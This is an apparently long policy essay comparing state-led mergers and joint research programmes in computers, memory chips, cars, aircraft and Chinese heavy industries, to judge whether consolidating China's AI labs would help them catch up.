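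Hyundai completed the purchase in July for $2.2 billion, as Tech Monitor reported, and promised savings of up to $6 billion over five years. Robert Fallon, a former head of Hyundai's main bank, later gave a much higher price. At an event reported by Columbia Business School (2008), he said that Hyundai paid 6.1 trillion won for a company worth 1.3 trillion, and that the cash part alone was twice LG Semicon's book value. The $2.2 billion was probably the cash part, since it was worth about 2.6 trillion won at the time, or twice 1.3 trillion. The rest of Fallon's figure was probably debt that Hyundai took over. He thought Hyundai should have objected to the debt but was under too much political pressure to do so.

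The merged company, soon renamed Hynix, started with 15.8 trillion won of debt, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hynix Once Under Scrutiny, Now SK's 'Top Contributor'*. When the chip market slumped in 2001, the company nearly went bankrupt. Its banks took control and cut the workforce drastically. In April 2002 they arranged to sell its memory business to the American company Micron in a $3.4 billion deal, but Hynix's board rejected the plan, as Naraine (2002) reported in *Hynix Board Rejects Micron Buyout*.

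Hynix then recovered quickly, and by 2005 it was the world's second-largest memory maker. *Hynix Semiconductor Global Pioneer* (2013), a business-school case, stresses Hynix's partnerships with companies overseas. The SK Group took over Hynix in 2012, and as SK Hynix the company became a leading supplier of the fast memory used beside Nvidia's AI chips.

The merger probably deserves some of the credit. Memory factories are very expensive and their products are nearly interchangeable, so a larger company can spread its costs over more chips. SK hynix gives this reason in its own history, saying that the market had become concentrated around a few large companies and that Hyundai's chip business needed the merger to survive. The theory also favours merging in an industry like memory, where engineers mostly know what they have to improve.

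But the way the government forced the merger almost destroyed the company. Euromoney's *Korea* says the deal "sowed the seeds of trouble" through debt, and credits the recovery entirely to the restructuring that followed. That may be too harsh on the merger. Even if all of Fallon's 6.1 trillion won ended up as debt, it would be less than two-fifths of what Hynix owed at its launch. Hyundai and LG had borrowed heavily before the merger, and they would have faced the same slump as separate companies.

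Without government pressure, Hyundai might have bought LG Semicon for less in 2001, or one of the two might have closed. The government's choice preserved both companies' factories and engineers at a high price, paid largely by creditors and shareholders. The creditors who kept funding Hynix looked foolish in 2001, but they were right about the business. Their rescue also shows a limit of the soft budget argument, because an investor who always stops funding a company when it loses money will sometimes close one that would have recovered.

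Hyundai's takeover left Samsung as a stronger domestic competitor, so Hynix always had a company to measure itself against and compete with for engineers. ICL had no such domestic competitor after 1968.

### Comparing mergers with joint research

The table below compares the cases. Its last column gives the position after five to ten years, or at the nearest date with good evidence.

| Case | What the state combined | Domestic rivals left | Target | Later position |
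|---|---|---|---|---|
| CII, 1966 | Two smaller computer makers | Bull, under US control | Catch-up | Merged with Honeywell Bull |
| ICL, 1968 | The two main makers of business computers | None of similar size | Catch-up, with a new design | About three years behind IBM |
| Unified System, late 1960s | Design work across the Soviet bloc | Science and defence designs | Catch-up | Mass-producing copies of IBM designs |
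| Japanese pairs, 1971 | Development within three pairs | All six companies | Catch-up | Fujitsu ahead of IBM in chips |
| VLSI project, 1976 | Part of five firms' chip research | All five companies | Close to the frontier | Lead in memory chips |
| Hynix, 1999 | Two memory makers | Samsung | Close to the frontier | Second in the world in memory |

The industries that kept strong domestic rivals did better than those that didn't. That supports joint research over full mergers, but six cases are too few to prove it, especially since all the successes are in East Asia and most of the failures are in Europe. The industries also started in different conditions. Japan paired growing companies, whereas Britain merged a profitable company with a loss-making one and Korea acted during a financial crisis.

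IBM's scale explains much of the European decline. People often remarked that IBM spent more on research than ICL earned in revenue. Unlike ICL, neither Philips nor Olivetti of Italy was the product of a state merger, yet according to Tech Monitor, Philips had left the computer business by the mid-1990s and Olivetti was in decline. But Fujitsu and Hitachi also competed with IBM and did well, so IBM's size can't be the whole explanation.

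Japan kept foreign computers at a disadvantage in its home market until the mid-1970s, which gave six companies time to grow. Britain offered ICL government orders but let American firms compete for all other customers. Korea's home market was also small, but this mattered less because memory chips follow common standards, so computer makers in any country can use them. Business computers were harder to export because customers had to trust a foreign supplier to maintain their machines and software for years. In ease of export, AI models fall somewhere between memory chips and business computers, since users abroad can easily switch to a Chinese model, but some governments and companies won't trust it.

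The choice of technology may have mattered most for ICL. Before the merger, Britain's System 4 range was based on IBM's architecture, while its 1900 series used a different one. Many of English Electric's engineers wanted ICL to build on System 4, but ICL rejected IBM compatibility, six years before Amdahl showed how profitable it could be. Two separate companies might have tried both approaches, in line with Nelson's argument for parallel attempts. But System 4 could still have failed without the merger, since it won only £3 million of orders in its first year.

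Owen (2012), in *Industrial policy in Europe since the Second World War*, concludes that the European record casts serious doubt on governments' ability to pick winning technologies. Japan's record suggests that companies' resistance to a government's plan can lead to a good result. MITI wanted a single operating system in 1966, but the companies refused. It then settled for three pairs of companies, and later for a research project that did not involve their products. Beijing has more power over Chinese companies than MITI had over Japanese ones, so Chinese labs might find it harder to turn a proposed merger into looser cooperation.

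A Chinese version of the VLSI project might develop software that makes it easier to train models on Huawei's chips. Every Chinese lab could use that software while still building its own models, but it wouldn't give any lab more chips. The Japanese companies pooled researchers and knowledge, so their success supports sharing research among Chinese labs more strongly than pooling compute.

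## State-led mergers in cars and aircraft outside China

Japan's carmakers resisted consolidation even more successfully than its computer makers did. In 1961 the trade ministry, MITI, drew up a plan to limit who could make which cars. The companies defeated it, and by 1980 they were building seven million cars a year. Europe's aircraft makers, by contrast, pooled their work on large airliners in Airbus, which eventually overtook Boeing. Both industries caught up with American leaders, so the number of companies can't fully explain their success.

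### Japan: the plan that would have shut Honda out

In the early 1960s Japan was preparing to open its car market to imports, and MITI thought the country had too many small carmakers for them to survive against General Motors and Ford. Toyota and Nissan made 83.3 percent of Japan's cars in 1950 but only 58.8 percent in 1960, according to *A History of Japan's Government-Business Relationship* (Genther, 1990). New companies kept entering the market, and by 1964 Japan had eleven carmakers. MITI called this "excessive competition" and feared that no company would make enough cars to bring down its costs.

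The plan would have sorted carmakers into three groups. One, probably only Toyota and Nissan, would have made ordinary cars. Two or three companies would have made speciality cars, such as sports cars, and another two or three minicars. The plan would have barred companies from making another group's cars and required newcomers to get the ministry's permission. China's "national team" list of 2017 also gave companies separate fields, but it didn't keep newcomers out.

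In December 1962 a committee that included the carmakers' presidents endorsed the ministry's general aims. A few weeks later the presidents balked when they had to discuss specific measures, because none of them wanted to lead the company that had to give way. One said that he was a member in the council, but "when I return to my company I am president".

MITI then included cars in a wider bill that would have let it promote mergers and specialisation in several vulnerable industries. The antitrust agency thought the bill would weaken competition law, the banks feared interference with their groups of companies, and the main business federation didn't want to give the ministry more power. The bill went before three sessions of parliament in 1963 and 1964, but parliament never acted on it.

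Honda, then a motorcycle maker, had the most to lose. It had planned for years to make cars, and the threat of a ban made it hurry. It showed a small sports car and a light truck in October 1962 and began selling its first car a year later, before it had finished testing. Technical faults forced Honda to withdraw the car and redesign it. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, later said the ministry had delayed him by at least a year. In 1982 Honda became the first Japanese company to build cars in the United States.

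### What the Japanese ministry achieved

MITI's one full merger of carmakers was between Nissan and Prince in August 1966. Nissan describes it as part of MITI's reorganisation of the industry. Genther gives more weight to Prince's finances, which were so poor by late 1964 that the president of its main bank was looking for a buyer and had already approached Mazda. MITI's minister then approached Toyota and, after Toyota declined, Nissan. In Toyota's *Section 2. Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital*, Eiji Toyoda instead recalls the offer coming from Prince's chairman. MITI helped to find a partner, and Nissan received a state loan of 8 billion yen ($22 million), but Prince would probably have needed a buyer anyway.

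Toyota also formed alliances with Hino and Daihatsu, which kept their separate identities. An attempt to combine Mitsubishi, Isuzu and Fuji Heavy Industries (the maker of Subaru) collapsed because the two smaller companies feared that Mitsubishi would absorb them.

In 1968 a senior official suggested consolidating the whole industry around Toyota and Nissan. The smaller companies looked abroad for protection. Mitsubishi announced a partnership with Chrysler in May 1969, and Isuzu and Mazda later made deals with General Motors and Ford. MITI had wanted mergers partly to keep American carmakers out of Japan, but its last plan gave Japanese companies a reason to let them in. A Chinese lab that feared a merger would find it harder to get protection from a foreign partner, as Beijing showed when it made Meta give up Manus.

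Historians disagree about how much power MITI had. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats*, argue that Japan's politicians seldom gave officials the means to direct industry, and that the government never tried to promote growth by intervening. The failed bill supports the first claim, since parliament refused MITI the powers it wanted. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the bill, at least for cars, because MITI did try to intervene. Genther finds that carmakers fought MITI over mergers but worked closely with it to delay foreign investment.

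Atsumi (2017), in *Infant industry argument for trade protection and Japanese automotive industrial policy*, similarly concludes that the merger policy "totally failed" but that import protection went almost exactly as planned. In 1965 a small Volkswagen cost 900,000 yen in Japan and the equivalent of 344,000 in Germany, while a Nissan Bluebird cost 583,000. Atsumi estimates that the Volkswagen would have sold for 720,000 yen without Japan's 40 percent tariff. Under this protection, Japan's car exports rose from about 7,000 in 1960 to 726,000 in 1970.

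Japan's success doesn't prove that MITI's plan would have failed. Toyota and Nissan kept about 60 percent of the market from the mid-1960s and might have done well as a protected pair. But Japan would have lost Honda as a carmaker, along with the pressure that the smaller companies put on the two leaders to innovate.

### Britain: how British Leyland lost its market

Britain's government wanted British Motor Holdings (BMH) and Leyland to merge, and they did. BMH, which owned Austin and Morris, was losing money in 1967 while Ford gained on it. Leyland was a profitable truck maker that also owned Triumph and Rover. EBSCO's *British Leyland Motor Corporation Is Formed* describes how Prime Minister Harold Wilson encouraged Leyland to pursue the merger. The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation (IRC), a state body set up to arrange mergers, offered to mediate and provide money. In January 1968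 BMH's chairman accepted terms that Leyland's Donald Stokes had largely dictated.

BMH made far more cars than Leyland, but investors valued Leyland at £217 million and BMH at £193 million, according to Honest John's *£410m British Leyland group created* (1968). The merged company had 250,000 employees. The IRC had a staff of about 30. Its supporters believed that being larger would let British companies specialise and export. According to the UK government's history of the mergers, the supporters paid too little attention to the markets where each company sold its products.

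The companies that became British Leyland had about 40 percent of the British car market in 1968. British Leyland's share was 30 percent in 1975 and 25 percent in 1977, according to *The death of the British car industry* (English, 2021). It had fallen to 20 percent by about 1979, according to a company document published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation.

The merger was supposed to save money by combining models and parts, but the company had done little of this by the time it ran out of cash. In April 1975 investigators led by Don Ryder told it to stop its models competing with one another and to use fewer different parts, as Honest John's *Government to take over Leyland in £1.5bn investment plan* (1975) reported. The state took control that October by buying £200 million of new shares, according to Hansard's *British Leyland*. Michael Edwardes, who became chief executive in 1977, complained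 that managers had forced a common Leyland identity on Jaguar and Land Rover. The company had therefore been readier to merge brands that customers valued as distinct than to share parts, which customers wouldn't have noticed.

In the computer cases, industries with strong domestic rivals did better. British Leyland doesn't fit that pattern, because it was failing even though Ford, General Motors and Chrysler all had factories in Britain. Its failure was clear from how it fared against these rivals, but it didn't have to close weak operations while the government was willing to pay for them. The Thatcher government also kept paying until it could sell parts of the business.

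It's hard to say how much of the decline the merger caused. BMH was already in trouble, and the British car industry suffered from strikes and poor management before 1968. Britain's entry into the European Economic Community in 1973 exposed its carmakers to more foreign competition. Hart (2026), in *British Industrial Policy*, sees the general weakness of British firms in international competition as the key to understanding the country's policy, which suggests that weakness led to mergers as well as resulting from them. But the merger tied a profitable company to a loss-making one, as Britain's computer merger did in the same year.

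Geoffrey Owen worked for both the IRC and British Leyland. His *Where now for UK industrial policy* calls British Leyland the most famous disaster among the IRC's mergers. Civitas' *Was British Leyland really an industrial policy disaster* (2013) defends the wider record of the 1970s, pointing out that Rolls-Royce needed state help to develop the RB211 aircraft engine, on which it built its later success. That is a good argument for some rescues, but Rolls-Royce had a promising product to finish, whereas British Leyland was so short of new models by 1979 that it turned to Honda for a car design.

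### South Korea: an order that lasted six years

In August 1980, during a deep recession, South Korea's military government ordered Kia to stop making cars and Hyundai to merge its car business with Saehan, which General Motors and the Daewoo group owned jointly. The government couldn't command General Motors as easily as a Korean company, and General Motors and Hyundai couldn't agree on who would control the merged company.

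In February 1981 the government settled for less, allowing both Hyundai and Saehan to make cars while Kia would make trucks and buses. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Automobile industry reorganization shifting into a higher gear*, officials had hoped in the late 1970s to build capacity for 2 million vehicles by 1986, but now planned for 600,000 cars, half of them for export.

Kia did surprisingly well under the order. It launched a 12-seat van, the Bongo, in August 1981 and had sold about 190,000 by 1985, according to Kia's *History*. The van was popular with families and small businesses. Kia also benefited because the policy stopped Hyundai from making small commercial vehicles.

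The government let Kia return to cars in 1987, with a small model designed by Mazda. By then Hyundai was already selling the Excel in the United States, where it sold about 169,000 in 1986. A merged company under joint control might not have sold cars there under its own name. Saehan's successor, Daewoo, supplied its small car to General Motors, which sold it as a Pontiac.

Hyundai took over Kia in 1998, after Kia went bankrupt in the Asian financial crisis. By then both companies had years of experience designing and exporting cars, and creditors and bidders had much better evidence of which was stronger than officials had in 1980. The case shows that a government can wait for competition to reveal the stronger companies and still end up with a large national one, though it can't show what a permanent ban on Kia would have done.

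### Britain's aircraft mergers around 1960

Britain had too many aircraft makers for the military orders it expected after the defence cuts of 1957. The government was the industry's most important customer, so it could demand mergers without buying any shares. It made clear that the contract for its next strike aircraft, the TSR-2, would go to a combined group. By 1960 most of the industry had joined one of two large groups, the British Aircraft Corporation or Hawker Siddeley, and Westland had taken over most helicopter work. Handley Page refused to merge on the terms offered, won little government work afterwards and failed in 1970. Beijing could put similar pressure on a lab through licences and access to chips.

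The industry's main problem was that it designed aircraft for too few customers, and mergers didn't solve it. The government cancelled the TSR-2 in 1965 as its costs rose. The Trident, a three-engined airliner, closely followed the requirements of one British airline and sold only 117, while Boeing sold more than 1,800 of its similar 727. The Trident's designers had already shrunk the aircraft to suit the airline before Hawker Siddeley took over their company, so the merger didn't cause that mistake. But the larger group had the same home customer, so it had little reason to choose differently.

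In 1977 the state nationalised both groups and combined them in British Aerospace. British companies had kept valuable skills, especially in wing design, and used them in a more successful European project.

### Airbus: pooling that worked

Before Airbus, European manufacturers built about 13 percent of the world's large passenger aircraft, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. In 1967 the French, West German and British governments agreed to pay for a European wide-body airliner, which became the A300. Britain withdrew in 1969, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed to build the wings. France and West Germany went ahead, and the partners set up Airbus Industrie in 1970.

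For its first thirty years, Airbus was a partnership of separate national manufacturers. Each built part of the aircraft, while the joint organisation coordinated the work and sold the finished planes. On the scale of consolidation used for the Chinese labs, early Airbus falls between sharing resources and a full merger, because its partners pooled one expensive product and kept their other businesses.

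Large aircraft are well suited to joint production because they are expensive to design and each additional one costs less to build. Suppose an airliner costs $2 billion to design. Four makers that each design their own and sell 100 must recover $20 million in design costs per aircraft, while a single maker that sells 400 must recover $5 million. Engineers usually assume, as a rule of thumb, that each doubling of total output cuts the labour needed per aircraft by about 20 percent. After two doublings, the 400th aircraft takes 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the labour of the 100th.

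Seabright adds in *National and European Champions* that large airliners differ less from one another than most other advanced products do. Airlines want to carry a given number of passengers a given distance, safely and at reasonable speed, using as little fuel as possible. A newcomer therefore needs commitment more than flexibility. He suggests that a soft budget constraint, usually a weakness, may have helped Airbus, because customers and competitors could see that its funders would not give up after a few bad years.

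Airbus sold very few A300s for several years in the mid-1970s, and a private investor might well have stopped investing. In 1978 the American airline Eastern ordered 23, after flying four for six months almost free of charge. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, thirty-three years after the consortium began, so a comparison after five or ten years would have left out most of its success.

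Governments could pressure Air France and Lufthansa to buy from Airbus, but an aircraft that sold only to those airlines would never recover its costs. Airbus also had to win foreign customers, whose decisions officials couldn't easily influence. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* considers attention to customers the biggest single reason for the company's success.

Britain and France had also worked together on Concorde, a supersonic airliner they began in 1962. It cost an enormous amount to develop, and only their two national airlines bought it for regular service. Seabright describes the project as driven by engineers rather than customers, although American restrictions also hurt it. Unlike the A300, which improved on a type of aircraft airlines already bought, Concorde was a new kind of airliner with an uncertain market.

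### What Airbus cost and who gained

In 1995 Seabright and Damien Neven used a simulation to estimate that European governments would earn a comfortable return on their investment in Airbus. Most of that gain came from profits Boeing would otherwise have made. Passengers and airlines gained only modestly, because lost economies of scale partly offset the benefits of competition, with Boeing making fewer aircraft than it would have without Airbus. Competition also weakened McDonnell Douglas, the other American manufacturer.

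These results depend on what would have happened without Airbus. Airlines had much more to gain from a European competitor if Boeing would otherwise have become a monopolist than if McDonnell Douglas would have survived as a strong competitor. An earlier simulation produced less favorable results for profits and didn't support Airbus officials' claim that the company would make money once it could offer a full family of aircraft.

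For a government that mainly wants to catch up, the relevant result is that Airbus gave Europe a lasting place in an industry it might otherwise have lost, rather than the gain to Boeing's customers. By that standard, Airbus is the strongest example in favor of state-led consolidation. Owen's survey of European industrial policy identifies aerospace as a notable exception to the region's weakness in high technology.

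### What separates Airbus from British Leyland

| Case | Pressure from the state | Domestic rivals left | Target | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British aircraft, around 1960 | Contracts for merged groups | Two main groups | Catch-up and frontier | Still well behind US makers |
| Japanese cars, 1961 | A failed bill, then loans | Most of the eleven carmakers | Catch-up | Exports up a hundredfold by 1970 |
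| British Leyland, 1968 | Persuasion and money | Three US-owned carmakers | Keeping up in an established industry | Nationalised after seven years |
| Airbus, 1970 | Joint state funding | Few in large airliners | Catch-up | Ahead of Boeing in deliveries by 2003 |
| Korean cars, 1980 | A direct order | Hyundai and Saehan in cars | Catch-up | Hyundai exporting to the US, Kia back in cars |

Airbus's partners could divide up the work on one design because they started with a new product and no customers. British Leyland inherited overlapping models, old factories and managers who had recently been rivals. Merging China's labs would be more like British Leyland, because each lab already has its own models and users. A joint project to build something that none of them makes yet would be closer to Airbus.

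British Leyland sold about 45 percent of its output abroad in the late 1970s and was Britain's largest exporter of manufactured goods in 1978, so exports alone don't distinguish it from Airbus. Carmakers also had to satisfy millions of buyers with different tastes and replace their models regularly, whereas Airbus could keep selling versions of the A300 for more than thirty years.

The conditions that helped Airbus don't guarantee success. Japan's manufacturers pooled their work on the YS-11, a conventional propeller airliner, and sold fewer than 200 before ending production in the 1970s. *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) finds that Japan's support for aircraft, petrochemicals and computers had very different effects, even though the government favoured limiting the number of companies in each.

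Economists also worked out why aircraft suited pooling only after Airbus had succeeded. It's easy to mistake the particular features of a single success for general conditions, and nobody can test how a private Airbus or an unmerged Leyland would have done in the 1970s. These cases can show that firms sometimes know better than planners and that pooling sometimes works, but not how often either happens.

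Like aircraft development, frontier AI has high fixed costs, and Chinese labs have a visible target in the best US models. But those models are replaced much sooner than aircraft. The A300 entered service seven years after governments agreed to fund it, then sold for decades. A Chinese lab that spent even one year matching a particular US model would finish after that model had been replaced, so it would need a carmaker's flexibility as well as funding on the scale of an aircraft programme.

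## Consolidation in China's own industries

Since 2015 the Chinese government has merged train makers, shipbuilders, steel mills and rare-earth companies. Most of these companies were already among the largest in the world, and the government mainly wanted them to stop undercutting one another or close surplus factories. Britain and France, by contrast, merged their computer makers because IBM was ahead of them. In cars and telecoms equipment, where China was behind, companies that officials hadn't chosen overtook the ones they had.

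### Trains and ships

Beijing split its shipbuilder in two in 1999 and its train maker in 2000 to introduce some competition among state firms. It later merged each pair back together.

The train makers, CNR and CSR, learned to build high-speed trains with help from foreign partners. By 2014 they ranked first and second in the world, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Political Centralization Drives Upcoming Industrial Consolidation*. But they bid against each other abroad, which led to needlessly low bids and some lost contracts. They also duplicated research and used inconsistent standards at home.

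The train makers CSR and CNR announced their merger on 30 December 2014. According to the Lowy Institute, the merger was ordered, reportedly out of frustration in the cabinet. The economist Brian Viard noted that managers on both sides reportedly opposed it. The new company, CRRC, listed its shares in June 2015. Yang reported in *Merger of train giants CSR and CNR flags consolidation in China* that it had almost the entire Chinese market for bullet trains and many other rail vehicles. In *Merger of two Chinese rail manufacturing companies*, Bütikofer (2016), a member of the European Parliament, put its turnover at more than twice that of its nearest competitor.

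The merger ended the bidding wars between the two companies, but it didn't open foreign markets. In 2024 CRRC withdrew from a Bulgarian tender after the European Union began investigating its subsidies.

It's harder to say whether the merger improved the trains. China's current high-speed train, the Fuxing, entered service in 2017, but work on it began about three years before the merger. Two CRRC factories, one from each of the old companies, still build their own versions. The versions can run coupled together because the national railway, their main customer, set common standards, which it could also have done if the companies had stayed separate.

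The shipbuilders CSSC and CSIC announced their reunion on 1 July 2019, exactly twenty years after their split. Caixin Global's *China’s New Shipbuilding Giant to Challenge Global Leader After Blockbuster Merger* (2019) puts their combined share at 49 percent of Chinese orders and 21 percent of global orders the year before. China had overtaken South Korea as the largest shipbuilding country while the two companies were rivals.

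Chinese officials had planned to merge the country's shipbuilding giants since about 2010, when business was near its peak but they expected a downturn, according to a source cited in the South China Morning Post's *Merger of China’s shipbuilding giants gets green light*. Yicai Global's *Chinese Shipbuilding Giants Plan Mega Merger 20 Years After Divorce* lists overcapacity, overlapping projects and weak innovation among the reasons for such mergers. The head of SASAC, the state-assets agency, said the merger would remove outdated capacity and speed up work on advanced ships, according to Ship Technology.

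Six years later the group's subsidiaries still overlapped in commercial shipbuilding and repairs, according to China Daily. The group's main listed companies also merged, but only in 2025. The group then had more than 530 ships on order, about 17 percent of the world total, according to Marine Link's *Top Chinese Yards Finalize Merger* (2025). Its share had not necessarily fallen from 21 percent, because the earlier figure covers one year's orders and the later one covers the whole backlog. The group has stayed very large, but a worldwide boom in ship orders after 2020 would have helped two separate companies as well.

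### Steel and rare earths

Chinese officials wanted larger steel companies partly so that they could bargain harder for cheaper iron ore with the few Australian and Brazilian companies that dominate the supply. In 2016 Beijing merged Shanghai's Baosteel with Wuhan Iron and Steel to form Baowu, which then took over mills from several provinces. S&P Global (2022) reported that Jiangxi province had agreed to transfer 51 percent of one of them, Xinyu, to Baowu. A Xinyu official told Mysteel that if the company had to be taken over, it was lucky to have Baowu as the buyer.

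The government wanted the ten largest steelmakers to produce 60 percent of the country's steel. By the time Baowu formed, the industry ministry had moved the deadline to 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baosteel-Wisco marriage sets stage for faster steel industry consolidation*. Analysts expected the merger to bring the share to 36 percent. By 2022 it was 43.6 percent, according to SMM's *Chinese steel firms are consolidating and restructuring* (2023). Baowu did gain a larger share of the car steel market, according to S&P Global (2021). But Steel Market Update (2018) found that officials had so far relied more on closing mills than on merging them. The mergers therefore explain only part of the fall in excess capacity after 2015.

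Beijing merged its rare-earth companies to gain control over prices. Rare earths are 17 metals that go into the magnets in electric cars and weapons, and China processes most of the world's supply. The government had first organised the industry into six groups. In *China's new rare earth merger hands it 'trump card' in global fight*, Li Jin of the China Enterprise Research Institute told the South China Morning Post that the six groups had not ended domestic competition or closed the technology gap with foreign companies that turn the metals into products.

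In December 2021 three of the six groups merged their rare-earth businesses into China Rare Earth Group. SASAC became the largest shareholder with 31.2 percent, and the three parent companies received 20.3 percent each, according to S&P Global (2021). State television said the merger was meant to increase China's power over global prices and help it use the metals to its strategic advantage. The Baker Institute's *Of Chinese Behemoths* (2022) puts the group's share of the world's mined supply at up to a quarter. One consultant cited in *Merger of Chinese rare earth producers could affect prices, analysts say* estimated that it would also produce about 70 percent of China's heavy rare earths, the scarcer kind.

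In April 2025 Beijing required export licences for several of these metals, and some foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets. The shortages showed China's power over the supply, but China had most of that power before the merger and used it through licences rather than the company's prices. The merger probably made the rules easier to enforce, because inspectors had fewer producers to watch.

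Innovation was at most a secondary aim of these four mergers, so they are better evidence of when Beijing merges companies than of whether a merger would help an AI lab innovate.

### The carmakers nobody chose

In the late 1980s Beijing picked six main producers of passenger cars, known as the "three big and three small". FAW, Dongfeng and Shanghai's SAIC were the big three. A 1994 policy aimed to reduce the industry to a few large groups and limited foreign carmakers to half of any joint venture. Officials expected the Chinese partners to learn from companies such as Volkswagen and eventually compete with them.

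A commentary published on Huxiu explains why this took so long. The foreign partners supplied the technology and brands, while the Chinese side provided land, workers and access to the market. Both made good profits, dealers could charge buyers extra, and local governments collected taxes, so nobody had much reason to risk money on a new Chinese design.

The challengers came from other industries. Geely made refrigerator parts and motorcycles before it built its first car in 1998, and it didn't receive national approval to make cars until 2001. BYD, a maker of phone batteries, got its licence by buying a small state carmaker in Xi'an in 2003. Both found ways around rules meant to limit the number of carmakers, and local officials often helped companies like them. Japan's failed 1961 plan would have excluded Honda in much the same way.

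BYD is now China's top-selling car brand, while Dongfeng and other older carmakers struggle to regain the market share they lost to electric cars, as Fortune reported in *Dongfeng jumps on bets consolidation will sweep China car market* (2025). The joint ventures' share has fallen from about 60 percent to 30 percent, according to Huxiu.

National subsidies for electric cars supported BYD for years, and electric motors removed much of the advantage that foreign companies had in engines. But the subsidies were open to many manufacturers. If officials had enforced their original list, the state could still have subsidised electric cars, but the money would have gone to companies with a profitable business in petrol cars.

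### Telecoms equipment

Huawei began in 1987 as a small private company selling imported telephone switches. The government had higher hopes for other companies. In 1995 it combined several state factories that made the same Chinese-designed switch into Great Dragon. Datang, which grew out of a state research institute, later led development of China's own 3G standard. Great Dragon faded within a decade, and Datang's parent merged with another state group in 2018. Huawei passed Sweden's Ericsson in 2012 to become the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment.

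Great Dragon resembles France's CII. Its factories had competed to sell the same design, and the merger gave them little they lacked. Huawei spent heavily on its own research and started by selling in small towns, where foreign companies had less presence.

Beijing also helped Huawei by encouraging state telephone companies to buy Chinese switches, and state banks later offered credit to Huawei's foreign customers. Several manufacturers received this support, and Huawei used it best. As with cars, officials were better at creating a market for Chinese products than at predicting which companies would make good ones.

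### Chips: the fund and its failed champion

China's semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, was set up in 2014 and buys stakes in many chip companies, so it is an example of the weakest degree of consolidation. Bamboo Works' *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence* reports that the fund raised 680 billion yuan (about $100 billion) over three phases and describes a record of corruption and waste.

Tsinghua Unigroup came closest to being a single champion. It grew out of Tsinghua University. Under its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, it bought two phone-chip designers and combined them into Unisoc. It also owned YMTC, a memory-chip maker that the Big Fund backed. Unigroup borrowed to buy businesses unrelated to chips as well, from property to online gambling, according to The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*.

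Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in late 2020, and a court ordered it into bankruptcy proceedings in July 2021. Caixin Global's *Bankrupt Unigroup Gets $9.4 Billion to Advance Restructuring* (2022) reported that two investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, led a consortium that paid 60 billion yuan to take over the company. Their investment vehicle became Unigroup's sole owner in July 2022, and Wise Road's Li Bin replaced Zhao as chairman, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup Completes Bankruptcy Reorganization* (2022).

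That year investigators detained Zhao in an anti-corruption campaign centred on the Big Fund. In May 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence, which judges usually commute to life in prison. Caixin Global's *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (2025) reports that he had moved assets and business to associates, costing state-owned and listed companies more than 1.4 billion yuan.

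The stolen money was small compared with the cost of the restructuring, so Unigroup's main problem was probably debt rather than theft. The company's connections gave lenders reason to expect that the state would rescue it. Instead, the state let Unigroup default, though its chip companies survived under new owners.

The chip industry as a whole has done much better than Unigroup. SMIC, which makes chips that other companies design, was the world's second-largest such manufacturer by 2025 sales, according to 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. Its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was a record $3.19 billion, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest, had revenue of about $33 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

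Chinese customers accounted for 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue, partly because US export controls left many Chinese chip designers with no alternative. Huawei, for example, lost access to TSMC in 2020 and now relies mainly on SMIC to make its Ascend AI chips. Neither company was formed through a state merger. SMIC started in 2000 with both foreign and Chinese investors.

The memory maker CXMT is a local champion that the city of Hefei helped found in 2016. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, more than five times SMIC's (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). A global shortage had pushed up memory prices, so this revenue may not last. But if Beijing had put all its funding for memory chips into Unigroup's YMTC, which specialised in a different kind of memory, China might have missed most of this boom.

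### Missions with a fixed target

Chinese leaders who want a centralised technology programme usually cite "two bombs, one satellite", the effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched the satellite in April 1970. Soviet advisers had left in 1960, and the country was poor and recovering from famine. From 1962 a committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could call on people and factories from any ministry.

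The programme had a fixed target. Other countries had already shown that each device worked, and the basic physics was well known. A test would show whether a design had succeeded. The government was the only customer, so price and consumer taste didn't matter, and a bomb that worked in 1964 would still deter an attack ten years later. This fits Qian and Xu's explanation of why centralised economies did well in nuclear technology.

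Even so, the leaders didn't rely on a single approach when they were unsure which would work. In 1960 they set up a second group to study the theory of the hydrogen bomb while the main weapons laboratory worked on the atomic bomb. They merged the groups only in 1965, and the combined staff explored several designs before one of them worked, a sequence that matches Arrow's advice.

An AI project could have a fixed target if, for example, Beijing wanted a model that matched a particular American one at hacking. Officials could test whether it did, and would care little about how many customers liked it. A project to keep up with the US frontier would have a moving target, and one to build AGI would have no agreed test of success.

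The C919 airliner had a commercial target. The government set up its maker, COMAC, in 2008 and asked it to build a plane like the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. COMAC had no domestic rival for aircraft of that size. The C919 took fifteen years to carry its first paying passengers, in May 2023, about twice as long as the Airbus A300 took. By the end of 2025 COMAC had delivered about thirty, fewer than the number of planes of that size Airbus delivers in an average month.

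COMAC has copied a known product, but slowly. Its position remains fragile because the C919's engines come from an American and French joint venture, and the US government briefly suspended engine exports in 2025. Most buyers are Chinese state airlines and leasing companies, so COMAC hasn't yet had to win over foreign customers as Airbus did. But Airbus was also slow to succeed, and it is too early to call the C919 a failure.

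### Solar and the campaign against involution

China's solar companies grew with local funding rather than under a central plan. Cities offered cheap land and loans to attract factories, and China came to dominate every stage of production. It also built far more factories than it needed. Prices collapsed in late 2023, and companies sold panels at a loss to keep their factories running.

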